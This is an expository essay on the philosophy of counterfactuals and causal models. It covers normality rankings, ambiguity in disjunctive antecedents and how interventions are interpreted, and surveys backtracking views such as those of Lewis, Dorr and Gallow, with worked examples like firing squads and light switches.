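Without the variable for neutralising poison, the equations for the antidote and the match have the same form. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish the two cases by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. Their test for causation uses only worlds at least as normal as the actual one. The match remains a cause of the fire, because a night with no lightning and no arsonist is more normal than the actual night.

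The antidote case is harder. Halpern and Hitchcock give rank 0, the most normal, to worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to worlds with one of them, and rank 2 to worlds with both. They say the antidote is not a cause because a world with poison is less normal than the actual one. But Huber points out that the world needed for the test, with poison and no antidote, has rank 1, and so does the actual world, with antidote and no poison. The test therefore allows the poison world, and the antidote still counts as a cause. Huber proposes comparing the poison world instead with the most normal world in which the assassin behaves as he actually did. That world has neither poison nor antidote, so it has rank 0, and the poison world no longer qualifies. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern instead uses an ordering on which the poison world and the actual world can't be ranked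 against each other. Both repairs give the verdict most people want, but the equations provide no reason to prefer one to the other.

The ranking does better with omissions. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to Billy forgets to treat him. Billy would have recovered if any of them had treated him, but it seems wrong to say the other 99 caused his continued illness. In Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking, a world where the assigned doctor treats Billy is more normal than the actual one, and a world where some other doctor steps in is less normal, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause.

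A normality ranking can also stop verdicts from alternating. Halpern proved that if a single event is not a cause, adding variables can't make it one, provided that it would be abnormal for the new variables to depart from the values their equations give them in the actual context. A second assassin with poison would be such a departure, so adding him could no longer make the antidote a cause again. The guarantee is weaker for a combination of events, which can go from not being a cause to being one, but can't become a cause again once it has stopped being one. Halpern admits that the normality condition is strong, since it means that whatever the new variables actually did was normal. But he thinks it is often reasonable, because people tend to leave variables out precisely when those variables take their expected values.

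What counts as normal depends on several kinds of norms. Halpern and Hitchcock list how often things happen, moral rules, institutional policies, and how hearts or spark plugs are supposed to work. Experiments suggest that all of these affect people's judgments about causes. Courts use norms too. If a seat belt weaker than the legal standard breaks in a crash, a court could treat it as a cause of the passenger's death. If the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force, the court would blame the circumstances of the crash. Two identical crashes in countries with different standards could therefore have different legal causes, even though the equations, the context and every counterfactual about the belt were the same.

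The main objection to the proposal is that the equations do not supply the ranking, so it has to be added to the model. In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, it is an explicit fifth component of a causal model, a label marking each value of a variable as default or deviant. Halpern and Hitchcock concede that modellers could abuse the freedom to choose a ranking. Anyone could deny that A caused B by ranking the actual world as more normal than every world needed for the test. They reply that research on norms at least gives people grounds for criticising a ranking, although it won't always pick out a single correct one.

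McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, objects that somebody would have to decide which norms count and how to weigh them when they conflict. If what causes what depends partly on who may take pens from a department's office, as in one of the experiments, then causation is not independent of human minds. McDonald would rather restrict which models people may use, by requiring a model to include any variable that carries part of one variable's influence on another while a separate path remains. Poison affects survival both directly and through whether the antidote neutralises it, so a model of the coffee example must include whether the poison is neutralised, and the antidote then isn't a cause. But if only Suzy throws, a model can leave out whether her rock hits the bottle, because her throw can't break it any other way.

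If everyone followed this rule, people with the same model would have one less thing to agree on. Halpern accepts that adding a variable is arguably the better solution in the antidote example, but thinks normality is still needed elsewhere. In an example from Jonathan Livengood, Jack and Jill both stay home on election day in a district that votes overwhelmingly Republican. Jack normally votes Republican and Jill normally votes Democrat. On the 2005 definition, each absence was a cause of the Republican victory, since either person's vote for the Democrat could have mattered if enough other people had switched sides. One could exclude Jack by making his preference exogenous, so that he never votes Democrat, but Halpern asks how strong a preference has to be before we take it as given. With a normality ranking, Jill's absence can be a better cause than Jack's, because voting Democrat would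 have been more normal for her than for him.

Gallow has tried to make causal verdicts depend less on the choice of variables. *A model-invariant theory of causation* (Gallow 2021) presents a theory whose verdicts stay the same when an inessential variable is removed. In the theory from *How to Trace a Causal Process* (Gallow 2023), adding variables never overturns a causal claim. The 2021 theory still relies on normality, since Gallow suggests that a cause is something that transmits deviant behaviour to its effect.

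A normality ranking is a poor guide to ordinary counterfactuals, whether or not it helps identify causes. Huber shows this with the forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. The most normal world without the match also has no lightning, so someone using only the ranking would conclude that there would have been no fire. Pearl's procedure holds the lightning fixed because it actually struck, so the forest still burns. Someone who imagines an ordinary night without the arsonist's match, rather than that particular night without it, would disagree with Pearl's answer while accepting every equation in the model.

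## Intervention points: how and where the antecedent is made true

Two people can hold the same background facts fixed and still disagree because they imagine the antecedent coming true in different ways. The argument's third premise rules this out by assuming that the antecedent specifies exactly one intervention, but many ordinary antecedents do not.

Take "had Lincoln not been assassinated". One night in April 1865, John Wilkes Booth shot President Abraham Lincoln at a theatre in Washington, while an accomplice stabbed the secretary of state, William Seward, at home. Lincoln could have escaped assassination in several ways:

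- Booth shoots and misses. The accomplice still stabs Seward, and Lincoln is back at work the next day.
- The police discover the plot that afternoon and arrest the conspirators. Nobody attacks Seward.
- The bullet hits Lincoln, but the wound heals. The accomplice stabs Seward, and the president can't work for months.

Two historians who agree about everything that caused these events could therefore disagree about whether Seward would have escaped injury. Adding detail to their model doesn't help. With a single variable for the assassination, they can only set it to "no", and the equations have to give one aftermath for three different situations. With separate variables for the plot, the shot and the wound, each situation is a different intervention, and the historians have to choose one. (Discovering the plot also changes a cause upstream of the shooting, which is a matter for the section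 on backtracking.)

### Not being a physicist

Albert Einstein said that if he were not a physicist, he would probably be a musician. Lassiter uses this remark in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* to show a gap in Pearl's procedure. If Einstein had said "if I were a musician", we would set his occupation to "musician" and work out the consequences. But "not a physicist" excludes only one occupation and leaves all the others, including barber, electrician and unemployed, so the procedure doesn't determine which value to set.

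The word "probably" adds another difficulty. Choosing a single occupation for Einstein, such as musician or electrician, makes it certain whether he is a musician, so no such choice makes him *probably* one.

Requiring the consequent to be true however the antecedent comes true is too strict. "If I ate less chocolate, I'd be thinner" can be reasonable to say even though the speaker could eat less chocolate but drink more beer. Lassiter suggests that people focus on the more likely ways for an antecedent to come true.

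### The two-switches experiment

Antecedents with "or" raise the same problem, since "A or B" is true if A, B, or both are true. Pearl's procedure has no intervention for "or", and a causal model doesn't rank these possibilities, as the example of the two independent switches showed. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018) tested how people interpret such antecedents in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*.

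They described a hallway light with a switch at each end. The light is on whenever both switches are in the same position. At the moment both are up, so the light is on. Each participant, recruited online, saw a wiring diagram and judged one of these five sentences:

| If … | the light would be … | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch A was down | off | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| switch B was down | off | 65% | 3% | 32% |
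| switch A or switch B was down | off | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| switch A and switch B were not both up | off | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| switch A and switch B were not both up | on | 22% | 32% | 47% |

The percentages cover 1,425 responses. Ciardelli and colleagues collected 2,299 and discarded 38%, mostly from people who misjudged a control statement that the light would be off if both switches were down.

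Each switch is either up or down, so "A or B is down" and "A and B are not both up" are true in the same situations. People mostly recognise this when the sentences stand alone. Two other groups were shown a picture with both switches down, and 81% of one accepted the "or" sentence while 91% of the other accepted the "not both" sentence. When each sentence was used as the antecedent of a counterfactual, 69% accepted the counterfactual with "or" but only 22% accepted the one with "not both".

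These results are a problem for Lewis's account in two ways. First, a similarity ordering ranks worlds, and the two antecedents are true at the same worlds, so the two counterfactuals should have the same truth value. Second, the low figure for "not both up" is a problem by itself. In any closest world where the switches are not both up, at least one switch is down, say A. No world with A down can be closer, because the switches would not both be up there either. So this is one of the closest worlds with A down, and most participants judged that the light would be off in those. The same reasoning applies to B. Anyone who accepts the first two sentences in the table should therefore accept the fourth, whichever similarity ordering they use.

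Ciardelli and colleagues explain the difference by saying that "A or B was down" presents two suppositions, and that people check the consequent under each one separately. "Not both up" presents a single supposition. It is false because A and B are both up, so under their rule, described earlier, both positions can change. Both switches might then be down, which would leave the light on.

Checking each side of "or" separately can lead to false conclusions if logically equivalent antecedents are interchangeable, as *Alternatives in counterfactuals* (Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg) explains. "Alice runs" is logically equivalent to "Alice runs, or Alice and Bob both run". Substituting one for the other, "if Alice ran, Charlie would run" implies "if Alice ran, or Alice and Bob both ran, Charlie would run". Checking each side separately then gives "if Alice and Bob both ran, Charlie would run".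 By the same steps, a match that would have lit if struck would also have lit if struck in a room without oxygen. Ciardelli and colleagues avoid this result by denying that antecedents true in the same situations are always interchangeable.

### Can similarity survive the experiment?

The "not both" sentence is harder to read, but this explains little of the drop in acceptance. When Ciardelli and colleagues changed the wiring so that the light was on only if both switches were up, 95% accepted the sentence with "or" and 85% accepted the one with "not both".

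Perhaps people take "A or B was down" to mean that exactly one switch was down. Schwarz, in *Champollion, Ciardelli, and Zhang on de Morgan's law*, notes that "every time I checked, switch A or switch B was down" suggests that they were never both down. But at most 19% of people read "A or B was down" this way when it stood alone, and linguists generally expect such readings to be rarer inside "if" clauses.

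Schwarz also thinks that some participants took "not both up" to mean "both down", which would explain why about 22% said that the light would be on. Leaving them out raises acceptance of the fourth sentence only to 28%. More promisingly, he suggests that the wording changes which worlds count as close. "A or B" draws attention to two independent switches, so moving both seems a bigger change than moving one, whereas "not both up" draws attention to their joint position, which makes "both down" as easy a change as any other. In support, Schwarz points out that it sounds odd to affirm one sentence and deny the other together. Ciardelli and colleagues reply that both sentences mention the same switches, so it is unclear why the wording should change the ordering of worlds.

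Other defenders blame the word "not". Romoli and colleagues replaced the switches with twins, Arthur and Bill, who are both on the left of a see-saw that balances if they sit on opposite sides. Participants were much less willing to accept "if Arthur was not on the left, the see-saw would be balanced" than the same sentence with "on the right" in place of "not on the left". When participants were asked to pick pictures of what things would look like, only 11% of those who read that Arthur was on the right included one with both boys on the right, compared with about half of those who read that he was not on the left and about three-quarters of those who read that the boys were not both on the left. "Not" apparently leads people to consider more possibilities, even when the sentence mentions only one boy.

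If people don't fully accept the sentences about one boy, their rejection of the "not both" sentence is less damaging to similarity theories. But when Ciardelli and colleagues tried "not up" in place of "down", 75% still accepted one of the sentences about a single switch and 65% accepted the other. That test is weak evidence, because they had to discard 72% of the responses.

Schulz, in *The similarity approach strikes back*, also blames negation, but her follow-up experiment is a problem for Ciardelli and colleagues too. In it, switch A is up, switch B is down, and the power has failed. Participants judged whether the light would still be off if the electricity was working and the switches were not both up. The switches are already not both up, so neither the similarity account nor Ciardelli and colleagues' account gives any reason to move them. The light would be off with the switches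 in different positions, yet 59% of participants called the sentence false and only 26% called it true. Apparently, just mentioning the switches led people to reconsider which positions the switches would be in.

The dispute over similarity is still open, but the experiment is evidence against the third premise whichever side is right. Participants had the same diagram and knew where both switches were, yet even the most common answer to the "not both" sentence was chosen by fewer than half of them.

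### Rules for weighting interventions

Several philosophers and linguists have proposed rules for antecedents that more than one intervention can make true. Rachael Briggs requires the consequent to be true under every such intervention. For "A or B", this means setting A, setting B, and setting both. Briggs saw no convincing reason to prefer one of these to the others. The rule makes "if A or B was down, the light would be off" false, because the light stays on if both are down. However, 69% of participants called the sentence true.

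Lassiter instead weights each intervention by its probability under the causal model. Suppose that on a given day in Washington the chance of rain is 2% and the chance of snow is 0.1%. "If it were raining or snowing, it would be raining" then has a probability of 0.02/0.021, or about 95%. Checking each side of "or" separately would give a badly wrong answer here, because it would require rain even if it were snowing. The same method can make sense of Einstein's "probably" by weighting each alternative career.

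Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, use the same interventions as Briggs but give more weight to those that disturb the original model less. They measure this disturbance by counting how many dependencies between pairs of variables an intervention destroys.

These rules can give opposite answers, as the example of a firing squad shows. A captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire and the prisoner dies. Either shot alone would have killed him. Whether he would still have died if the soldiers had not both fired depends on how many of them hold fire. He dies if only one does and lives if both do.

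Briggs's rule does not make the sentence true, because he has to die in every case. The rule of Ciardelli and colleagues does not either, because it allows cases where neither soldier fires.

For Rosella and Sprenger, stopping one soldier destroys one dependency, that of the soldier on the captain. Stopping both destroys three, because neither soldier depends on the captain any more and neither does the prisoner's fate. Each case is weighted in inverse proportion to the number of dependencies it destroys, so stopping each soldier alone has weight 3/7 and stopping both has weight 1/7. The prisoner still dies if only one soldier is stopped, so the probability of death is 6/7, or 86%.

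Lassiter's rule needs to know how reliable everyone is. Let each soldier have a 10% chance of not firing when ordered, and let the captain be strict, with a 99% chance of giving the order. The chance that exactly one soldier fires is 0.99 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.178. The chance that neither does is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.020. The prisoner therefore dies with a probability of 0.178/0.198, or 90%. If the captain is soft-hearted and gives the order only half the time, the same calculation gives 0.09/0.595, or 15%. (Lassiter's paper prints 28%, but this doesn't follow from its formula.)

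| Rule | Strict captain | Soft-hearted captain |
|---|---|---|
| Briggs | False | False |
| Rosella and Sprenger | 86% | 86% |
| Lassiter | 90% | 15% |

Everyone in this example agrees about who fired and why, and about the chance of every possible failure, but their answers can still be as different as 15% and 86%. Lassiter gets the low figure by no longer assuming that the captain signalled and reconsidering whether the captain would have. Using Lassiter's weights but keeping the signal fixed would give 0.18/0.19, or 95%, for either captain.

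None of the rules fits every example. If 90,000 fans came to a concert, then surely there would still have been a big crowd if not all of them had come. But the rule of Ciardelli and colleagues allows that nobody would have come. A similarity ordering that minimises the number of changes implies that exactly one fan would have been missing, which is oddly precise. On Lassiter's rule, if each fan had a 10% chance of staying at home, the crowd would have been a little over 80,000. That makes the counterfactual true, but it also implies that thousands would have been missing, because the rule resets every fan's decision to those odds even though all of them actually came.

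Lassiter's rule suggests an explanation for the "indeterminate" answers about the switches. If nobody knows how the switches got into their positions, the three combinations in which they are not both up are equally likely. The light is off in two of them, so the sentence has a probability of only two-thirds.

### Raising someone's total cholesterol

An antecedent can specify an exact value without specifying a single intervention. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol. It includes low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which in their example protects against it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives a numerical version, in which LDL and HDL are measured as differences from the average, total cholesterol is LDL + HDL,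 and a patient's heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL, plus random noise.

What would the score have been had a patient's total cholesterol been one unit higher?

- If the extra unit is all LDL, the score rises by 2.
- If it is all HDL, the score falls by 1.
- If it is half of each, the score rises by 0.5.

Someone who had only observed patients would predict 0.5. In this example LDL and HDL vary independently and by the same amount, so people with one more unit of total cholesterol have, on average, half a unit more of each. The prediction is correct for comparing patients but may not be for the effect of a drug or a diet. Two doctors who share a model containing only total cholesterol would both answer 0.5 and might not notice that the question was ambiguous. If they shared the finer model, they would have to decide how much of the extra unit is LDL and how much is HDL.

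### Which actions count as interventions

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this problem affects every causal model. An intervention is an operation on a model, whereas an experimenter does something in the world, such as prescribing a diet. The model makes no testable prediction about the diet until somebody decides which intervention the diet corresponds to. They call this correspondence an *interpretation*.

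They illustrate the danger with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes as well. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too. He tries other actions until one leaves A unchanged, and she says her prediction has come true. But she would have rejected any experiment that contradicted it. Someone who believed that B causes A could dismiss Omar's last experiment in the same way, by saying that he had interfered with A to stop it from changing.

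Sofia's interpretation is circular because an action counts as an intervention exactly when it has the effects her model predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this interpretation, no experiment can refute a model that fits the observational data. Even a diet that raised LDL by one unit and the heart disease score by 2 would not refute the total cholesterol model, since its defender could say that the diet had also intervened on heart disease.

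It is surprisingly hard to avoid this circularity. Consider four conditions that an interpretation might reasonably meet:

1. If an action has the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions one is considering.
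4. An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates statistical dependencies that the causal graph excludes.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that only the circular interpretation meets all four conditions, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. So anyone who wants a causal model to make testable predictions has to give up at least one of them. For example, one could insist that every action changes a single variable, and reject the model if an action's effects don't fit.

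Another proposal is to count only the simplest action that would make the antecedent true. Suppose researchers pay inactive volunteers to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and the volunteers take up vigorous exercise to compensate. This would be a bad test of smoking's effects because there is a simpler way to make people smoke, without the exercise. Smoking doesn't have to be the only change, since smokers also carry lighters and take breaks.

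However, people who share a causal model can disagree about what is simplest. In another example, someone can go to any of three places on the left, two of which contain a prize. If the simplest way to "go left" is to pick one of the three at random, going left wins two times in three. If it is to walk to the nearest place, which has no prize, going left never wins.

Researchers in an established field usually share conventions about what counts as changing one thing. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that people share these conventions with language models, which increasingly both propose experiments for people to run and judge the results. They don't test this, and a language model may have learned many of the conventions from scientific papers. But their argument shows that agreement on all interventional distributions is a less secure starting point than it seemed, because two reasoners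 could write down the same distribution for "total cholesterol one unit higher" and still expect different results from the same diet.

### When history departs from its course

An intervention also needs a time. Jørgensen and colleagues cite work by Reisach and others on how a causal graph can leave open which moments its variables refer to. McHugh and Klochowicz discuss an example from the philosopher Andrew Bacon in which two balls, A and B, sit on facing slopes. If either falls, it rolls down and up the other side and knocks the other off. A light turns green if A leaves its place first and red if B does. "If A fell, the light would turn green" and "if B fell, the light would turn red" both seem true. But if the model records only whether each ball falls at some point, the two antecedents lead to the same result, since both balls fall either way. To tell them apart, we have to suppose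 that one particular ball falls at a time when the other is still in place.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett added time to the similarity account. He proposed that we consider worlds that obey the actual laws and make the antecedent true, and choose those closest to the actual world at the time the antecedent is about. This handles the case of the two balls, because the closest world when A falls is one where B hasn't moved.

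"Had Lincoln not been assassinated" could be about the moment of the shot or about his death the next morning. If it is about the shot, the closest worlds may be ones where Booth misses and Lincoln is unharmed. If it is about the next morning, they may be ones where Lincoln is unconscious with a bullet in his head, but alive. Lewis's list of similarity criteria favours a late departure from actual history, but only if a small miracle is enough. A misfiring pistol would take a much smaller miracle than a healed brain, so by these criteria Lincoln probably escapes unharmed, while Seward is still wounded in the attack on him that night. A historian who wants to know how Lincoln would have governed after the Civil War might also choose the misfire, because it changes little else. A historian of policing might instead suppose that someone had uncovered the plot.

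## Backtracking: whether the past may change

The historian of policing saves Lincoln by changing something that happened before the shooting. Pearl's procedure never does this, because an intervention leaves the antecedent's causes as they were. To *backtrack* is to keep every equation and change earlier conditions to make the antecedent true. The argument's last premise is that the person and the AI system both intervene and neither backtracks.

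In ordinary speech, people sometimes hold the past fixed when they consider a counterfactual and sometimes let it change. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, someone stands at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement. "If I had jumped, I would have died" seems true. But if the person has no wish to die, "If I had jumped, it would only have been because someone had put up a safety net" also seems true. No single reading makes both sentences true, because the net would have saved the jumper.

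The choice can reverse the answer even in a small model. Take the earlier firing squad, in which either soldier's shot was enough to kill, and add a court that orders the execution, with everyone always obeying. Would the prisoner have died if the first soldier had not fired? If we intervene on that soldier, the captain still signals, the second soldier fires and the prisoner dies. If we backtrack, the first soldier didn't fire because the captain gave no signal, and the captain didn't signal because the court gave no order. The second soldier then doesn't fire either, and the prisoner lives.

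### Why something has to give

The laws of nature are *deterministic* if they and the state of the world at an earlier time together settle everything that happens later. Suppose that the actual laws are deterministic and that you did not blink a moment ago. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, shows that three plausible claims then lead to an absurdity:

1. Had you blinked, the distant past would have been the same.
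2. Had you blinked, the actual laws of nature would still have held.
3. If two things would each have been so, then whatever follows from them together would have been so.

If the world is deterministic, the actual past and laws together imply that you did not blink. Holding both fixed therefore gives the absurd result that had you blinked, you would not have blinked. We can still reason about counterfactuals in a deterministic world. Dorr points out that we can easily work out what would happen if certain dominoes fell in an imaginary world that we know to be deterministic.

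*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2023) explains that a causal model presents the same choice. The model's equations correspond to the laws, and the values of its exogenous variables, called the context, correspond to the initial conditions. Intervening breaks an equation and keeps the context, while backtracking keeps the equations and changes the context.

### One garden, three harvests

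In the earlier tomato example, sunshine (X), leafiness (Y) and harvest (Z) follow the equations X = U1, Y = X + U2 and Z = X + Y + U3. This year U1 and U2 were 1 and U3 was −1, so Y was 2. Intervening to set Y to 3 gave a harvest of 3.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues use the same equations and numbers to ask what would have happened had someone *observed* Y to be 3, with every equation still in force. Since Y = X + U2, the season must have been sunnier, or U2 must have been higher, or both. Here are three of the infinitely many possibilities:

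| What explains the extra leaves | X | U2 | U3 | Harvest (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something other than sun, such as richer soil | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| A sunnier season | 2 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Half of each | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 3.5 |

Richer soil gives the same harvest as the intervention. More sun gives a larger one, because sun adds to the harvest directly as well as through the leaves.

To choose among these possibilities, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a *backtracking conditional*, which gives the probability of each alternative context given the actual one. For the garden, they give each exogenous variable a bell curve centred on its actual value. A wider curve means that the variable changes more readily in the imagined season. The next step is to keep only the contexts in which Y is 3 and work out the harvest in each.

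On average, the extra unit of leafiness is split between X and U2 in proportion to the variances (the squared widths) of their curves. If the curves are equally wide, each gets half and the expected harvest is 3.5. If the curve for sun is twice as wide as the other, sun gets four-fifths and the expected harvest is 3.8. If it is half as wide, sun gets one-fifth and the expected harvest is 3.2.

The backtracking conditional measures how close each possible world is to the actual one. Once the equations are fixed, each context determines the value of every variable, so it is a complete world as far as the model goes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest reasonable requirements for the conditional. For example, the most probable context should be the actual one, and going from one context to another should be as probable as going back. But all three settings of the widths meet them.

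The causal model doesn't supply the widths either. Its probability distribution describes how much sunshine varies from year to year, not how far an imagined version of this year may depart from the real one. Someone could decide to use the first as a measure of the second, but that would be an additional rule. One could even ignore what actually happened and draw the imagined context from the original distribution. If each exogenous variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the expected harvest is then 4.5, because this year's pest disappears as well. (A psychological model discussed in the next section has a single *stability parameter* for how strongly the actual values persist.)

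Two gardeners can therefore share the equations, the distribution and the context, everything on the earlier list of five, and still expect different harvests. This can happen even if both backtrack, because backtracking brings back Lewis's problem of how to rank possible worlds.

People who backtrack can also agree even when their causal models differ. Suppose that a lamp and a fan are always on or off together. One person thinks that the lamp turns on the fan, another that the fan turns on the lamp, and a third that a hidden switch controls both. All three can say that if the fan had been off, the lamp would have been off. If they instead imagined an intervention that turned off the fan, only the person who thinks the fan controls the lamp would conclude that the lamp would have been off. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that backtracking answers depend only on which outcome each context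 leads to, so people with the same contexts, probabilities and backtracking conditional can disagree about what causes what and still agree on these counterfactuals.

### Small miracles or slightly different pasts

If philosophers could show that one reading is always correct, reasoners could agree by adopting it. Much of the debate has been about which of Dorr's three claims to reject.

Lewis rejects the claim about laws. On his ranking of worlds, the past would have been the same until shortly before you blinked, when a small miracle in your brain would have led to the blink. This fits how we use the past in everyday reasoning. "If John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months" relies on what John actually did in those months. Lewis doubts that a world with the actual laws could stay almost the same as ours for its whole past and then diverge, because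 small differences tend to grow.

Dorr rejects the claim about the past. On his view, if you had blinked, history would have been different all the way back, but only microscopically until just before the blink. In our best deterministic theories, a small enough change to the initial state keeps the world as close as one likes to the actual one for any finite time. The tendency of small differences to grow worried Lewis, but it helps Dorr, because worlds that were almost indistinguishable a few seconds ago can differ now in whether a neuron fires or where a roulette ball lands. Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, list Barry Loewer among the other philosophers who hold the laws fixed and let the past vary.

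Dorr's main argument against miracles concerns a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a simple, true deterministic law. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on his lectern, the law would have been false, and his career would have rested on a mistake. A defender of miracles can reply that the law would have held apart from one tiny exception. But the philosopher claimed that the law has no exceptions. Dorr adds that believing Lewis's view would cure the philosopher of regret, because after any foolish act he could reflect that his life's work would have been mistaken if he had acted sensibly.

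A similar example against Dorr would need someone whose career rested on a claim about the early universe that, given the laws, rules out the glass of water. Dorr replies that such a claim would have to specify a huge number of particles to absurdly many decimal places, so nobody could formulate it in physical terms. Deterministic laws, by contrast, are probably simple enough to defend in a debate.

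Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, uses bets to argue that both views lead to trouble. Suppose you are certain that no miracles ever happen. Bet A pays $10 if there are none and $0 otherwise, while bet B pays $1 if there are none and $11 otherwise. You should obviously take A. But *causal decision theory* recommends whichever act would lead to the best expected result, and on Lewis's view choosing differently would have taken a miracle. B therefore looks better whichever bet you take. If you take A, you expect to win $10 but have to think that B would have won you $11. If you take B, you expect to win $1 and have to think that A would have won you nothing.

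On Dorr's view, the same thing happens with bets on the exact initial conditions of the universe, since those conditions would have been different had you chosen differently. For this case, Gallow has to assume that someone could be confident of an exact description of those conditions, and Dorr thinks we can't be.

Gallow rejects the third claim. Your choice doesn't causally influence the laws or the initial conditions, so if you had chosen differently, the laws would still have held. It is also true that the initial conditions would have been the same. But it doesn't follow that both would have been so together. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* explains that, on this theory, a counterfactual is true if some correct causal model makes it true, and the variables in a correct model must be able to take every combination of values. One correct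 model contains your choice and whether there is a miracle, and another contains your choice and the initial conditions. No correct model contains all three, because the actual initial conditions and the absence of miracles together rule out any other choice.

The post objects that Gallow's theory implies you should accept a bet that the laws hold and a bet on the actual initial conditions, but gives no advice about a single bet that combines them. It also raises the question of whether the theory makes it impossible to represent the causal structure of the whole world, since two correct partial models can't always be joined.

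### How far back to go

Lewis and Dorr agree on most everyday counterfactuals. In a real firing squad, a microscopic difference in the first soldier's brain could have stopped him from firing after the captain had signalled. Dorr can therefore keep the laws of nature and still say that the prisoner would have died. Under backtracking, the small model implies the opposite because its only exogenous variable is the court's order, so it cannot represent such a slight difference.

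Some antecedents do need large changes to the past. "If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon, the United States would have had no president" seems true if everyone in the line of succession was in the city. But no comet was close enough, so if the laws held, one would have had to be on a different path for weeks or even years. Astronomers would probably have seen it coming, and officials would have evacuated the city. Dorr is willing to call the sentence false. He also allows us to hold fixed what the astronomers saw, in which case a freak arrangement of air molecules would have deflected the comet's light whenever they looked. Two people who accept Dorr's view and the same physics could therefore disagree about whether the country would have had a president.

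Even people who try to keep the past fixed in a counterfactual usually have to change some of it. Holguín and Teitel imagine people in New York who say, "If we were at Wimbledon right now, we'd be enjoying the tennis." If the past stayed fixed up to this moment, they would have crossed the Atlantic in an instant and would be too bewildered to enjoy the tennis. So we imagine that they made plans and took a flight, the kind of lead-in that philosophers call a *ramp*.

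Pearl's procedure changes the antecedent by intervention and leaves its causes as they were, so it doesn't allow a "ramp", an earlier change that leads up to the antecedent. The blog post on Gallow gives an example from Jonathan Bennett in which a dam bursts and sweeps away several cars on a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died. But if we intervene to remove the cars and hold fixed that they had just driven onto the road, the model may imply that there would have been an inquiry into their disappearance. To avoid this, we have to suppose that the cars never entered the road, which changes a cause of the antecedent.

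Holguín and Teitel suggest that backtracking may simply mean allowing longer ramps. If so, the premise that neither reasoner backtracks would need a limit on ramp length, and two people could reasonably choose different limits.

They also doubt that the dispute between Lewis and Dorr has a general answer, because in some conversations we suppose large changes to the laws. In the nineteenth century, Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light with a spinning toothed wheel. In a physics lesson, it can be sensible to say, "Had Fizeau got the same results with a slightly faster wheel, light would have been slightly faster." Someone checking the apparatus might say instead that another part of it would have been different. The first speaker supposes a different law of nature and the second a different set-up, although they may know exactly the same physics.

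### Backtracking within causal models

Several philosophers have built backtracking into causal models, and their accounts differ about what to change. Vandenburgh discusses Eric Hiddleston's example of a ceremonial cannon. Lighting the fuse has a 95% chance of causing an explosion, which always produces a flash and a bang. Someone lit the fuse, and there was a flash and a bang. The question is what would have happened if there had been no flash.

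| Account | Would there have been a bang? | Would someone still have lit the fuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Yes | Yes |
| Hiddleston | No | Yes |
| Vandenburgh, basic version | No | Not necessarily |

Pearl's procedure removes the flash and nothing else. Hiddleston makes the change as small and as late as the laws allow. Since the fuse can fail, Hiddleston's account supposes that someone lit it and nothing exploded. Vandenburgh's basic account allows either a failed fuse or an unlit one, so we can't conclude that someone lit it. Vandenburgh also shows that adding a preference for later changes gives Hiddleston's answer.

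The antecedent "had there been a flash but no bang" is harder to handle by backtracking, because no context produces one without the other. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, Fisher's account backtracks where the laws allow it and otherwise makes as few interventions as possible. They sketch a more flexible way to combine backtracking with interventions, in which each equation has a switch that can override it. Anyone using it must decide how readily to flip each switch as well as how readily to change each exogenous variable.

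Backtracking answers can also depend on possibilities that a modeller might reasonably ignore. Suppose that the court gave no order, nobody fired, and soldiers fire only on the captain's signal. Vandenburgh's basic account then implies that if the first soldier had fired, the captain would have signalled. This is no longer true if we add an exogenous variable that lets the soldier fire without a signal, however unlikely such a shot is. Two people could therefore agree about everything that normally happens in a firing squad and still disagree about the counterfactual, because only one of them included this unlikely possibility in the model.

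Pearl avoids backtracking because it can lead people to mistake correlation for causation. Vandenburgh gives the example of a central banker who is thinking about lowering interest rates. The banker would be wrong to reason, "If I lowered rates, the economy would be in the state it is usually in when banks lower them, so output would rise," because the decision won't change the state the economy is already in. Vandenburgh therefore adds an exogenous variable for decisions that don't respond to the economy, so that one can change the interest rate without changing its usual causes. This gives the same result as an intervention.

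### Two questions in the same words

The banker needs to know what a decision would cause, but an economist trying to explain an unexpected rate cut might ask what would have had to be different for the bank to leave rates alone. James Woodward, whom von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, thinks that interventions suit questions about what causes what, while backtracking suits diagnosis and questions about how the past would have had to be different. On this view, neither reading is the correct one in general, because the two have different truth conditions.

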